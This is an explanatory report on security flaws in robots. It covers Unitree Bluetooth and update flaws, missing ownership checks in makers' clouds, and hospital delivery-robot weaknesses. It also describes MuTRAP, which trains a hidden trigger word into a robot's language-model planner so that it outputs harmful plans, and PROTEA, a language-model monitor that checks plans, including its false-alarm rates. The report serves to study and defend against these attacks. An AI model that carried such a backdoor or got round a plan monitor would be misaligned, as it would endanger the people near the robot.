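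Robots without ROS 2 can have the same problem if they use DDS carelessly. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes a flaw in the Unitree Go2 robot dog that gave an unauthenticated attacker on its network root access through DDS messages. To exploit a second flaw, in a later software version, the attacker altered ready-made actions stored in the owner's phone app. In both demonstrations, pressing a button on the robot's handheld controller ran the planted program, so an owner could have triggered it long after the attacker had left.

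The Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces and security teams use, shows how shared Wi-Fi can defeat an emergency stop. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it, watch its cameras and trigger its emergency stop without logging in. Another flaw let an attacker cut off the operator and keep them from regaining control. Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, listed no solution. Neither robot dog is mainly a social robot, and researchers found all of these flaws, but the flaws show why a social robot's stop button has to bypass the network as well as the language model.

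### One Bluetooth secret for every robot

During set-up, many robots receive the Wi-Fi network name and password from the owner's phone over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published an attack on this set-up feature in four models from the Chinese maker Unitree: the G1 and H1 humanoids and the Go2 and B2 robot dogs. They named the attack UniPwn, and its main vulnerability ID is CVE-2025-35027.

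The robots encrypted the set-up messages, but every unit used the same key, which Makris had already published in July. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), anyone who had the key could also pass the robot's check for authorised users. A shared key cannot stay secret for long in a product that anyone can buy, because one buyer can extract it and expose every other robot.

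Once past the check, the attacker could exploit a second flaw, known as command injection. The robot's software inserted the network name and password into an operating-system command and ran it with root access. It did not check whether either contained another command, which would also run. So an attacker within Bluetooth range could gain root access without touching the robot or joining its Wi-Fi.

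Makris and Finisterre's published demonstration only restarted the robot, but Makris warned that an attacker could instead install a hidden program that sent out data and blocked new software. The G1 and H1 can serve as social robots, while the robot dogs are mainly for other uses. IEEE Spectrum said UniPwn was, as far as it knew, the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid, although IOActive had taken over a NAO seven years earlier. Nobody has reported a real attack with UniPwn on a robot in a public place, but Makris was worried about a Go2 that police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that the force had ignored attempts to warn it.

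A safer design would give each robot its own key and accept set-up messages only for a few minutes after someone presses a button on the robot. It would also treat network names purely as text and run the set-up program without root access. Only replacing the shared key would keep strangers out but still let any authorised user gain root access, according to AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from a hacker group.

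Unitree responded slowly. The researchers first contacted the company in May 2025. According to AHA!'s timeline, Unitree indicated in July that a fix might take years, and IEEE Spectrum reports that it stopped replying that month. After publication, Unitree announced on 29 September that it had completed most of the fixes and would send out updates soon. On 7 October, AHA! confirmed that recent updates did not address this flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) lists the G1 and H1 as affected up to software version 1.4.4, and the dogs up to 1.1.8.

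Similar flaws continued to appear. In May 2026, *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) reported that Benn Jordan had run commands on one of the dogs through the Wi-Fi password. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) lists another command injection flaw in the Go2, published in October and not known to have been used in an attack. Until the maker has fixed a robot, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches recommends turning off its Bluetooth and connecting it only to an isolated Wi-Fi network. He added that owners may have to hack their own robot to secure it, which would be difficult for a hotel.

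### The G1 EDU in 2026

In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme published two new ways to gain root access to the G1 EDU, the education and research version of the humanoid. Both worked on software up to version 1.5.2. INCIBE rates them as high severity in *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) and *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), the second of which covers the Bluetooth flaw.

By this time each G1 EDU had its own key, but a nearby attacker could still get it. The robot gave an encrypted copy to any Bluetooth device in range, and only Unitree's cloud could decrypt it. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) explains that the cloud did so for anyone with a free account, without checking whether that person owned the robot. With the key, an attacker could reach the Wi-Fi set-up program, which did not properly limit the length of its input. Overlong text overwrote neighbouring memory and changed what the program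 did next, which led to root access.

The other flaw, CVE-2026-76639, was in the robot's chatbot, which lets users upload documents for it to draw on. The chatbot did not check the file name, so a specially chosen name could place the file in a folder that another program trusted, and that program would then run it with root access. Laskov (2026) notes in *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* that an attacker could get in through the robot's network socket or its own Wi-Fi access point. Checking where an upload ends up would fix this flaw, and requiring a login for the robot's internal messages would keep strangers from reaching the upload function.

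Unitree handled these reports much better than those of 2025. It added the missing ownership check to its cloud in July 2026, before Laflamme published, and paid him at least $5,000. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), the Bluetooth attack now requires an account linked to the target robot or a key the attacker already has. A former employee whose account is still linked to the robot, or someone who collected its key before July, might therefore still get in.

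The flaws in the robot itself took longer. In late August, The Hacker News could not find a software version that definitely fixed either of them. Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, and Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that it blocks the Bluetooth attack, though Laflamme has not checked this himself. It is less clear whether the update also fixes the chatbot flaw. Owners should still install it and keep strangers off the robot's Wi-Fi.

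Laflamme lists things an attacker could do with a G1, including spying through it, making it say obscene things in public and switching off its collision detection. The robot weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms), so without collision detection it could seriously injure a child.

### Could the attack spread from robot to robot?

A worm is a program that copies itself from one device to the next without human help. Makris and Finisterre called the 2025 flaw wormable because a hijacked robot has a Bluetooth radio and a computer it can use to attack others, and the shared key works on every affected robot. A hijacked robot could look for vulnerable robots nearby and take them over, and they could then do the same. AHA! adds that an attacker could walk the first robot towards others to bring them into range.

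This describes the flaw accurately, but it doesn't show how far a worm would spread. Laflamme tested robot-to-robot spread for the 2026 Bluetooth flaw on two G1s in one room. Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) repeated the claim that the attack could pass to the next G1 in range "and so on indefinitely". The attack can keep spreading only while there is another G1 in range. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* is more cautious, and notes that real spread depends on how owners configure, update and run their robots.

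The two flaws also differ in how a maker can stop a worm. A worm using the 2026 flaw would have needed Unitree's cloud to decrypt each new robot's key, so one change to the cloud broke the attack Laflamme had demonstrated, without owners having to do anything. A worm using the 2025 flaw would not have needed the cloud, so Unitree would have had to update every robot, and the worm could have blocked the updates on robots it had already infected.

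### A trade hall and a town

To see why distance matters, suppose one infected robot is among 60 others with the same Bluetooth flaw. They all stand still at random positions with Bluetooth switched on, and the attack always works within 20 metres. That range is an assumption, because Bluetooth can reach much further across an open square, while a crowd or a concrete wall can shorten its reach.

If N vulnerable robots are spread over an area A and the range is r, an infected robot has on average k = Nπr²/A of them within reach. With 60 robots and a range of 20 metres, k is about 7.5 in a trade hall of 100 by 100 metres (60 × 1,257 / 10,000) and about 0.003 in a town of 5 by 5 kilometres.

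A worm may stop spreading even when k is above 1, because robots that stand close together have mostly the same neighbours, so many of the attacks would hit robots that are already infected. For points scattered at random on a large flat area, mathematicians have found that long chains form only when k is above about 4.5. This is a rough guide for a hall, which is small and has edges.

| Setting | Vulnerable robots | Range | Average in reach (k) | Likely spread |
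|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade hall | 60 | 20 m | 7.5 | Most of the hall |
| Trade hall, half of the robots patched | 30 | 20 m | 3.8 | Part of the hall, then it usually stalls |
| Trade hall, signal weakened by crowds | 60 | 10 m | 1.9 | A few robots |
| Town | 60 | 20 m | 0.003 | About a 1 in 330 chance of reaching even one |
| Town, long range | 60 | 100 m | 0.075 | About a 1 in 14 chance of reaching even one |

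Halving the range cuts k to a quarter, because k grows with the square of the range. Patching half of the robots only halves k, but in this hall that is enough to bring it below 4.5. The unpatched robots are then safer too, because the worm has fewer ways to reach them.

The hall is close to a worst case. Sixty vulnerable robots from one maker might gather at a robotics fair, but a hotel or shopping centre would seldom have more than a few. Some robots would also be switched off or have Bluetooth disabled, and the worm would spread even more slowly if its attack failed half the time.

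The town figures understate the risk because robots move. A robot with a 20-metre range that walks through the town covers a strip 40 metres wide and would come within reach of a vulnerable robot about once every 10 kilometres, though few humanoids walk that far in a day. The worm is more likely to spread through a rental company that sends its robots out to hotels and events and brings them all back to one depot. If the robots are switched on there, one that caught the worm at a trade fair could infect the rest overnight, and the company would deliver them to customers the next morning. The company could prevent this by keeping Bluetooth off in the depot and checking each returning robot's software before putting it near the others.

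## How can an attacker take over robots through the maker's cloud?

An attacker can take over robots through the maker's cloud by logging in with an ordinary account and sending commands to robots that belong to someone else. This works when the cloud authenticates the account but doesn't check whether that account may control the robot. Unlike someone who attacks over Bluetooth or the local Wi-Fi, this attacker can be in another country. Because a maker usually runs one cloud service for all its customers, the missing check can expose every robot it has sold.

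### How a command travels

A manager's app usually reaches the robot through the maker's cloud. The venue's firewall normally blocks connections from outside, so the robot opens a connection to the cloud and keeps it open. Details vary between makers, but a typical command takes four steps.

1. The manager logs in, and the cloud gives the app a token, a long string of characters that serves as proof of the login.
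2. The manager taps a destination. The app sends the cloud the command, the robot's identification number and the token.
3. The fleet management service finds that robot's open connection and passes the command along it.
4. The robot sets off and reports its position and battery level, which the service shows in the app.

In this design, the robot receives no information about which account sent the command. It accepts any command from the cloud, so the service has to check ownership before step 3.

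The same check should apply to the reports robots send back. Each DJI Romo, a household robot vacuum, sent its serial number and the rooms it was cleaning to the maker's servers every three seconds, according to *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* (2026). Anyone who can read such messages can learn a lot about a building without sending the robot any commands.

### Two accounts and two robots

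Suppose Anna manages a hotel with robot 1 and Ben manages a restaurant with robot 2, both from the same maker. The table shows how the maker's cloud responds to five requests, with and without an ownership check.

| Request | Authentication only | Authentication and ownership check |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger without a login commands robot 1 | Refused | Refused |
| Anna commands robot 1 | Accepted | Accepted |
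| Ben commands robot 2 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Anna commands robot 2 | **Accepted** | Refused |
| Ben commands robot 1 | **Accepted** | Refused |

In the fourth row, the service correctly authenticates Anna, then lets her send Ben's robot wherever she likes. Better passwords would not prevent this because Anna is using her own, and encryption would only stop other people from reading or changing her command on its way to the cloud.

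The first three rows look the same in both columns, so developers can miss the flaw. A tester with one account and one robot would find that everything works. To find the problem, the tester needs a second account and a second robot, and has to think of trying one account with the other account's robot.

A researcher known as tokay0 bought two Shark robot vacuums and used one to take control of the other through the maker's cloud. Each vacuum identified itself to the cloud with a digital certificate, and the certificate from one let him command the other. On models with the hardware, he could also get the live camera picture, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password, Modern Robotics & A.I. reports. Over 24 hours he saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one region of the cloud, and about 674,000 of them gave a reply linked to the command feature. He didn't take those vacuums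 over, but such a flaw can affect a whole fleet because a program that can command one stranger's robot can repeat the request with other serial numbers.

The fix is for the cloud to check on every request, for every function, that the account making the request owns the robot. Unitree's cloud lacked this check and decrypted the G1's Bluetooth key for any account holder. Long, unpredictable identification numbers make robots harder to find, but they can't replace the check, because another function may reveal the numbers.

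### Pudu's restaurant and hospital robots

Pudu Robotics is a Chinese company whose BellaBot robot carries food to restaurant tables. Its other models clean floors, disinfect rooms and make deliveries in hotels, offices and hospitals. In *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company*, BobDaHacker (2025) describes finding on 12 August 2025 that almost every function of Pudu's management service checked for a valid login but not whether the user had any right to the robot.

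Anyone with a valid login could list the robots at a particular venue, read the history of calls to them, send them on new errands and change their names and settings. One request could cover the call history of up to 20,000 venues, and the service did not limit how many requests an account made. The post doesn't say how a stranger would get a login, but staff at any of Pudu's customers would probably have one.

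BobDaHacker, a pseudonymous security researcher, lists things an attacker could have done:

- In a restaurant, send meals to the wrong table, cancel every task at the busiest hour, or have the robots circle the dining room playing music.
- In a hospital, redirect deliveries of medicine, send cleaning robots into operating theatres, or make disinfection robots skip critical areas.
- In an office, have a FlashBot, a delivery robot that can have arms and use lifts, take confidential papers to the back door.

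These are conjectures, and BobDaHacker doesn't describe trying any of them on robots at work. Cancelling every task at lunchtime is more plausible than stealing papers, because it takes little more than access to the robots' task lists. Stealing papers also requires someone to leave them within the robot's reach and nobody to question why the robot is picking them up. The harm from a diverted medicine delivery would depend on how quickly a nurse notices that it is late and whether the compartment is locked.

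BellaBot, like other restaurant robots that carry trays, is a borderline social robot, and it works in public places. A researcher discovered the flaw, and there are no reports of criminals using it.

BobDaHacker wrote to Pudu's sales, support and technical teams on 12 August and to more than 50 staff addresses on 21 August, but got no answer. BobDaHacker then told some of Pudu's largest customers, including the Japanese restaurant groups Skylark Holdings and Zensho, that anyone could control the robots on their premises. Pudu replied within 48 hours, promising a fix by the end of the week, and delivered it two days later. BobDaHacker thought ChatGPT had written the reply, which still had a placeholder for the sender's email address. In the post, published on 29 August, BobDaHacker accused Pudu of acting only when its revenue was at risk.

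On 3 September, after a video meeting with the company, BobDaHacker corrected this account. Pudu had not received the first emails to sales and support. It started on a fix as soon as it saw the report through other channels, but made contact only once the fix was ready to deploy. The placeholder was an editing slip. BobDaHacker admitted being wrong to assume malice and blamed the delay on a communication breakdown. Pudu has since set up an email address for security reports and is upgrading its security response centre.

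The correction makes Pudu look disorganised rather than indifferent, but it seems to rest on what the company said in the meeting. It doesn't explain what happened to the messages sent to more than 50 staff. One reply described the fix as still in development, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that Pudu waited until the fix was ready. The "other channels" may well have been the customers. Strangers could still access the robots for up to 17 days after the first report.

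### Companion robots and vacuum cleaners

Eiliko is a small companion robot from Energize Lab that talks with children and adults at home. In October 2026, The Verge reported that the researcher Sammy Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from about 68,000 Eilikos, apparently every one in active use. More than 31,000 user profiles belonged to children, according to TechSpot's article on the investigation, *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026).

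The service had also profiled people from what they said, recording their ages, jobs, relationships and personality traits alongside their email addresses. One profile described a 52-year-old woman as isolated and slow to trust her family, details that could help a fraudster target her. Azdoufal could search the conversations by keyword, and a search for "suicide" returned passages in which users asked about death.

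A Verge reporter bought an Eiliko and talked to it for ten minutes. It told the reporter, "Your secrets are safe with me." Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes.

Azdoufal could also change the robot's memory and its language model's instructions. The reporter's Eiliko then insisted that the Earth was flat and that the reporter's parents had died in a car accident. Some of the model's safeguards still worked, and it warned against getting into a stranger's car. But in a later test the robot spoke sexually explicit, coercive commands. The attack resembles replacing the Reachy Mini Lite's system prompt, except that Azdoufal did not have to be on the robot's network. He said an attacker could change the whole fleet at once, though he demonstrated the change on only one robot.

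Energize Lab did not reply to Azdoufal and the journalists, who tried more than ten email addresses and contacted employees on LinkedIn (Bliźniuk, 2026, *Ta zabawka może szpiegować wasze dzieci. Słodki robot nie dba o prywatność*). The company had promised in its documents to encrypt voice recordings and delete them right after processing, but it stored the data on its servers as readable text. Bliźniuk adds that anyone who knew where to look could get in. If so, the service may have lacked proper authentication as well as ownership checks.

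Azdoufal had found a similar flaw in February 2026 while trying to steer his DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's cloud, and extracted the token that proved he owned it. The servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (2026) reports that he could watch their cameras, switch on their microphones and compile floor plans of the homes.

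DJI said it had found the flaw itself in late January and fixed it with two automatic updates, on 8 and 10 February. But a spokesperson had first told The Verge that the problem was fixed the week before, and about half an hour after that statement Azdoufal showed that thousands of vacuums were still sending him data. Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* notes that the journalist's review unit was among them. DJI later acknowledged a fault in how its servers checked permissions. It also pointed out that it had always encrypted the connections, but encryption didn't stop someone the servers had wrongly accepted as the owner.

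Eiliko's records contained what people had confided to a companion, while the Romo gave a live view of people's homes. Both cases involved household products, not robots in public places, but public robots have a similar cloud design, with a camera or microphone, a permanent connection to the maker, and a single service that controls access. The same flaw in a guide robot would expose fewer private rooms but many more people.

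Remote control can also put people in physical danger. In a 2026 demonstration, Andreas Makris, one of the two researchers behind UniPwn, controlled Yarbo robot lawnmowers from Germany and nearly ran over a Verge editor in the United States, according to OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026). These mowers are also household machines. An attacker abroad sees only what the robot's cameras show, perhaps with a delay, and may miss a child stepping in front of the robot whom someone standing next to it would see.

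### Earlier cases

Makers have had warnings about such flaws since at least January 2017, when the security company Rapid7 reported several in the Double, a wheeled stand with a tablet that shows a remote user's face as it moves around an office. The maker's cloud let anyone read records of past and current sessions without a login, including serial numbers and GPS coordinates. The tokens that let someone drive a robot never changed or expired, so a stolen one would have worked indefinitely. Rapid7's *R7-2017-01* (2017) also describes a weakness in Bluetooth pairing, which the maker did not consider serious and did not plan to fix. Double Robotics stated that no sensitive customer data had been exposed, but this seems inconsistent with the session records that Rapid7 could read.

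Rapid7 and CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, decided not to give the Double's flaws CVE numbers because only one copy of the faulty server software existed and owners had nothing to install. That reasoning is sensible, but it means a count of CVEs can leave out flaws that expose a whole fleet.

In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee found four flaws in temi, a voice-controlled social robot on wheels that also makes video calls. Trellix's *robot character analysis reveals trust issues* describes it as the standard choice for remote consultations in Israeli hospitals. Bereza (2020) explains in *Assembling VULNtron* that an attacker needed only the victim's phone number to join or intercept calls and even gain the owner's privileges. One flaw made temi answer the attacker's calls automatically, which NVD's *CVE-2020-16169 Detail* says gave access to its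 audio, video and motors. McAfee demonstrated the attack but did not report any real cases.

The third early case involves a server inside the building. Aethon's TUG robots carry medicines and meals through hundreds of hospitals. They are borderline social robots because they can greet people with a few set phrases. In late 2021, the security company Cynerio was working for a hospital when it noticed odd network traffic from a lift. It traced the traffic to the robot fleet's server, which left its security checks to the web browser of whoever connected. Attackers control their own browsers, so they could skip the checks.

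Someone without a login could create an administrator account on the server that controlled a hospital's TUG robots, then drive the robots, open their medicine drawers and see through their cameras. Cynerio's *JekyllBot 5 Vulnerability Report* (2022) gives the worst of the five flaws a CVSS score of 9.8. The first hospital had kept its server off the internet, but Cynerio found several others that had not, and it could have controlled their robots from its own laboratory. It avoided the dangerous tests and warned the hospitals. Because each hospital had its own server on site, an attacker who broke into one could control only that hospital's robots.

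### When the cloud stops working

An attacker can also do harm by making the cloud unavailable, an attack called denial of service. The effects are the same as if someone cut the network cable outside the building, and they depend on how much the robot can do without the cloud. A delivery robot that steers with its own sensors can often finish its current trip, but it will receive no new ones. If it calls lifts through the cloud, it may wait on the wrong floor. A guide robot that relies on the cloud for speech recognition and its language model will fall silent or repeat a few stored phrases. A remotely controlled robot should stop, because nobody is steering it.

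One method is to flood the service with requests. Large services are built for heavy traffic because the robots alone produce so much. At the Romo's rate of one message every three seconds, 7,000 robots send about 2,300 messages a second, and 100,000 would send about 33,000. An attacker with few computers would therefore do better to send small requests that take the service a lot of work to answer. Pudu's service might have been vulnerable to this because it accepted 20,000 venues in one request and did not limit repeated requests, although BobDaHacker did not report trying it.

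Makers can limit how much load each account can place on the service. They should also have robots wait a random time before reconnecting. Otherwise the whole fleet will try to reconnect at once and may overload the service again.

An attacker who already controls the fleet can put it out of service without overloading anything. On Aethon's server, an intruder could cancel the robots' tasks and delete the accounts of staff who could otherwise fix the problem. Paganini (2022) reports in *JekyllBot:5 flaws allow hacking TUG autonomous mobile robots in hospitals* that the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed denial of service among the possible results.

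An attacker with such control could also demand a ransom. In one hypothetical scenario, described by BobDaHacker, the attacker cancels every Pudu robot's tasks and displays a payment code on the robots' screens. This would be alarming but probably short-lived, because the maker could block the account and add the missing check, as Pudu did within days of replying. In a second hypothetical scenario, the attacker breaks into the maker's servers and encrypts the data that the service needs. This would give the attacker more leverage, because customers could not fix their own robots and would have to wait for the maker to restore its backups or pay.

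As with ransomware, an outage would hurt a hospital more than a restaurant. Suppose a hospital has 20 robots that each make four deliveries an hour, and a porter needs ten minutes per delivery. Replacing the robots would take 800 minutes of work every hour, or more than 13 porters.

During an outage, hospital staff would need a physical key to open any compartment that holds medicine. A remotely driven robot should stop as soon as its connection drops. A delivery robot that did the same could block a lift or a fire exit, so it should first move to a safe place if it can do so with its own sensors.

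### Quick repairs and slow replies

Makers use the cloud because it supplies computing power that the robot lacks and spares a restaurant from running its own server. It also lets the maker monitor the whole fleet for problems and fix a flaw for every customer at once. The cases above allow a rough test of the claim about fixing flaws.

| Case | Where the fix had to go | Time from report or discovery to fix |
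|---|---|---|
| Double, 2017 | Cloud | 7 days, for two of three flaws |
| temi, 2020 | Robots and phone app | Up to 5 months |
| Aethon, 2022 | Server in each hospital | Some months |
| Pudu, 2025 | Cloud | Up to 17 days |
| DJI Romo, 2026 | Cloud | About two weeks |
| Energize Lab, 2026 | Cloud | No fix reported by 19 October |

The two companies' patching times are not strictly comparable. McAfee told temi's maker about the flaws on 5 March 2020. Kahan (2020), in *McAfee reports severe security flaws in Israeli personal assistant robot Temi*, reported on 6 August that the company had patched them, but it may have done so well before then. Aethon had to send its customers several patches, and some hospitals' robots also needed new firmware and an updated operating system. *ICS Advisory* (HHS, 2022), a US health department alert, listed every server version before 24 as affected.

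The makers are right that they can fix flaws quickly in the cloud. Those fixes took days or weeks, and owners had little or nothing to install. SharkNinja also repaired its vacuums' permissions from the cloud, in July 2026. The fastest response came from Bondu, which makes a talking plush toy, not a robot. Thacker (2026) records in *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* that the company took its exposed management page offline ten minutes after receiving the full report and fixed the flaws by the next day.

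A maker that can repair 68,000 robots in an afternoon through the cloud is no safer than one with slow updates if nobody at the company reads reports of security flaws. Most of Pudu's delay came before the right people had seen BobDaHacker's findings, and Energize Lab never answered. Rules on how companies must handle such reports could help more than better technology.

A quick repair also doesn't protect robots before anyone reports the flaw, when an attacker may already know of it. Suppose a maker has 5,000 robots, 20 in each of 250 hospitals. If a cloud flaw takes 14 days to fix, the total exposure is 70,000 robot-days (5,000 × 14). If each hospital has its own server and takes 90 days on average to update it, the exposure is 450,000 robot-days. By this measure the cloud is more than six times better. But an attacker who finds the cloud flaw before the fix can stop all 5,000 robots in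 one morning, while one who finds the on-site flaw must get into each hospital separately to reach its 20 robots. The cloud is therefore the better choice against a thief or voyeur who works through targets slowly, but the worse one against someone who wants to disrupt every hospital at once.

The evidence for central monitoring is weaker. Outside researchers found most of these flaws, and DJI credits an internal review, not an alarm, with finding its own. An unidentified client stayed connected to a lawnmower maker's message server for 49 days before researchers noticed it. In the Aethon case, the first clue came from traffic on the hospital's own network. Only the maker can see one account suddenly commanding robots in 24 countries, which should stand out. But monitoring can help only if someone has decided what counts as abnormal account activity and will act on the alert.

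Makers could keep most of the benefits of the cloud without letting it authorise commands on its own. A robot could store its own list of authorised staff devices and accept commands to move or open a compartment only with a digital signature from one of them. The cloud would still deliver the command, but an attacker could no longer control the robot just because the cloud failed to check who owned it. This would be less convenient, because a hotel that lost its tablet would have to register a new one at the robot itself, and the maker's support staff could not move the robot without the hotel's consent. An attacker could also still use the update server to install software that removes the signature check.

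## How do software updates and suppliers open a way in?

An attacker can get into a robot by altering an update before the robot installs it. Suppliers can also open a way in by building undisclosed remote access into a robot, or by delivering a component that someone has tampered with. Ordinary defences such as passwords and firewalls often don't help, because the robot treats its maker and suppliers as trusted.

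### Six steps of a safe update

Suppose a maker finds a flaw in its lobby robot's software and wants to replace version 7 with version 8. A safe update takes six steps, and skipping any of them gives an attacker an opportunity.

1. The maker builds version 8 on a protected computer, from code that its staff have reviewed. An attacker who gets into this computer can add a backdoor before anyone signs the software, and every later check will accept it. Researchers have demonstrated something similar with a robot's language model, described below.
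2. The maker signs the finished file. It calculates a short fingerprint of the file, H(file), and combines this with a private key to produce a signature. Without a signature, a stranger can pass off altered software as the maker's. Unitree's robots had a weakness of this kind.
3. The robot downloads the file over an encrypted connection, after checking that it has reached the genuine server. An attacker who controls an unprotected connection can't forge the signature, but can hold back version 8 so that the robot keeps its flaw. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, found that the Unitree G1's chat program did not check its server's identity. He did not show the same fault in the update program.
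4. The robot recalculates the fingerprint and uses the maker's public key to check that the signature matches. If it skips this check, it will install anything. Tapia, the bedside hotel robot, had this flaw.
5. The robot refuses versions older than the one it has. Otherwise an attacker could reinstall version 7, which has a genuine signature, and exploit the flaw that version 8 repaired. On a G1, for example, going back to version 1.4.4 would restore the Bluetooth flaw of 2025. This example is hypothetical.
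6. The robot keeps version 7 until version 8 has started properly, then blocks it. Without a way to recover, a power cut or a malicious file could put the robot out of service. IOActive's NAO ransomware could disable the factory reset to prevent such a recovery.

Encrypting updates can't replace signing them. Unitree encrypted its updates, but an attacker could obtain the key material, alter an update and have the robot accept it, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-1442 Detail* (2026). Ordinary encryption uses the same key to lock and unlock a file, so a robot that can decrypt updates also contains the key needed to encrypt altered ones. A signature uses two keys, and the one on the robot can check signatures but not make them.

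The flaw appeared to affect every product Unitree was selling on 26 February 2026, including humanoids that can serve as social robots. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) rates its severity as high, with a score of 7.8. But according to NIST, there was no publicly documented way to install an altered update without the owner's knowledge. An attacker would probably have to trick the owner or already have access to the robot.

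### Repairs and backdoors take the same route

A manufacturer can use the same update system that repairs its robots to install a backdoor on all of them. An attacker can do the same by stealing the private signing key and gaining access to the update server, without finding a flaw in the robots themselves.

Refusing updates is usually riskier than installing them, because published flaws are now easy to exploit. The maker can reduce the risk of a malicious update by keeping the signing key in a device that never reveals it and by requiring two employees to approve each release.

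A robot maker can also release updates in stages. Suppose a maker with 5,000 robots updates 50 of them and waits a day before updating the rest. If someone notices a problem that day, a tampered update reaches only 1% of the fleet. Meanwhile, the other 4,950 robots keep any flaw the update was meant to fix. A day's delay is reasonable for a routine update, but a maker might wait only an hour if attackers are already using the flaw. Waiting doesn't help against a backdoor that does nothing until the attacker activates it.

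### A trigger hidden in a language model

A signature confirms who released the software, but not that it is harmless. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this problem with a planner, a language model that turns a request such as "serve apple" into a list of actions. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) reported that the team, from Binghamton University, presented the work at the 2026 IROS robotics conference.

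Many robots share a large model on a central server. A developer can adapt it to a setting such as a kitchen without changing the model itself, by training a soft prompt, a small set of numbers sent to the model with each request. In MuTRAP, the attacker supplies the training examples or does the training, as a contractor might. The attacker needs no access to the robot's hardware and cannot change the central model.

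The attacker adds a trigger word to some of the examples and pairs them with a harmful plan. If F is the model, P the soft prompt, x a request and t the trigger, training adjusts P to make this sum as small as possible:

L(F(P, x), y) + L(F(P, x, t), y′)

Here y is the normal plan, y′ is the harmful one, and L measures how far the model's answer is from the desired plan. The first term keeps the robot working normally, so a buyer's tests are unlikely to find anything wrong. The second trains the model to produce the harmful plan when it receives the trigger.

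Al Nahian and colleagues tested seven open models with two triggers each and found attack success rates of 97.3% to 100%. The measure gives partial credit, so a plan scores points for finding and picking up a knife even if the robot never cuts anyone. But a full attack has three harmful steps, so even the lowest score means that at least about 92% of plans contained all three. Without the trigger, the models avoided harmful steps at least 99.4% of the time. In a household simulation, the tampered planners did slightly better on average at ordinary tasks than the clean ones.

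An attacker who wants several trigger words has to choose them carefully. When the team used ten triggers taken from earlier studies or picked at random, unrelated words also set off the harmful plan 71.6% of the time, which a tester would soon notice. The rate fell to 2.5% when the team used a program to search for suitable triggers.

In a laboratory demonstration, the researchers used the planner to control a robot arm on a wheeled base, with a toy knife and a toy hand on the table. When they asked it to "serve apple" and added the nonsense word "herical", it produced a plan that ended with cutting the toy hand. The machine was not a social robot in a public place.

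In a lobby, anyone could say the trigger, although speech recognition software might transcribe a nonsense word as an ordinary one. The harm would also depend on what the robot can do. A guide robot, for example, might open a compartment or lead a guest into a staff corridor. The experiments covered only household tasks and models of up to about 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how well the attack works on large commercial models.

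In *PROTEA*, the same group (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) designed a defence in which a second, trusted language model inspects each plan before the robot carries it out. The simplest version judges the whole plan at once. The full version ignores irrelevant objects and judges one action at a time, keeping track of changes such as bleach being added to a cup that the robot later uses for coffee.

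To test it, the team took 750 harmless household plans and made dangerous versions by inserting 91 harmful behaviours, some of them spread out among harmless steps. The table shows the results for three of the six judging models.

| Judging model | Harmful plans detected: whole plan | Harmful plans detected: step by step | Alarms that were correct: whole plan | Alarms that were correct: step by step |
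|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

Judging step by step made these models raise alarms about harmless actions, such as walking towards a bin. The method considerably helped the other three models, which detected only 51% to 79% of the harmful plans when they judged whole plans.

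The test didn't use plans from MuTRAP, so it gives no detection rate for that attack. A plan that openly says to cut a hand should be easier to detect than one that hides its purpose. False alarms may be the bigger obstacle in practice. If a lobby robot makes 1,000 plans a day and the judge wrongly stops 1% of them, staff will deal with ten interruptions a day, perhaps for years without a single attack, and may well switch the judge off.

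### When the maker goes out of business

A robot can outlast the company that fixes its software. Aldebaran, the French developer of Pepper and NAO, filed for bankruptcy in February 2025 and laid off much of its staff, according to The Robot Report. A judicial panel put it into receivership that June. The company had stopped making Pepper in 2020 or 2021, and said it had sold about 20,000 NAOs and 17,000 Peppers in 70 countries.

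The Chinese company Maxvision bought Aldebaran's core assets in July 2025. heise online's *Pepper and Nao rescued* reported that the purchase included the technology and rights for the Pepper and NAO robots, and that both would continue. In August, Maxvision created a French company, Maxtronics, to carry on NAO's development, sales and customer support. Maxtronics does not mention Pepper when describing this work, so Pepper's owners have less reason to expect repairs.

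When a manufacturer stops supporting a robot, newly discovered flaws go unpatched and functions that need the manufacturer's cloud may stop working. If the manufacturer also lets its domain name expire, a stranger could register it and answer the robots' update requests. Robots that check signatures would reject a false update, but others might install it. This attack is hypothetical, and nobody has reported it against Pepper or NAO.

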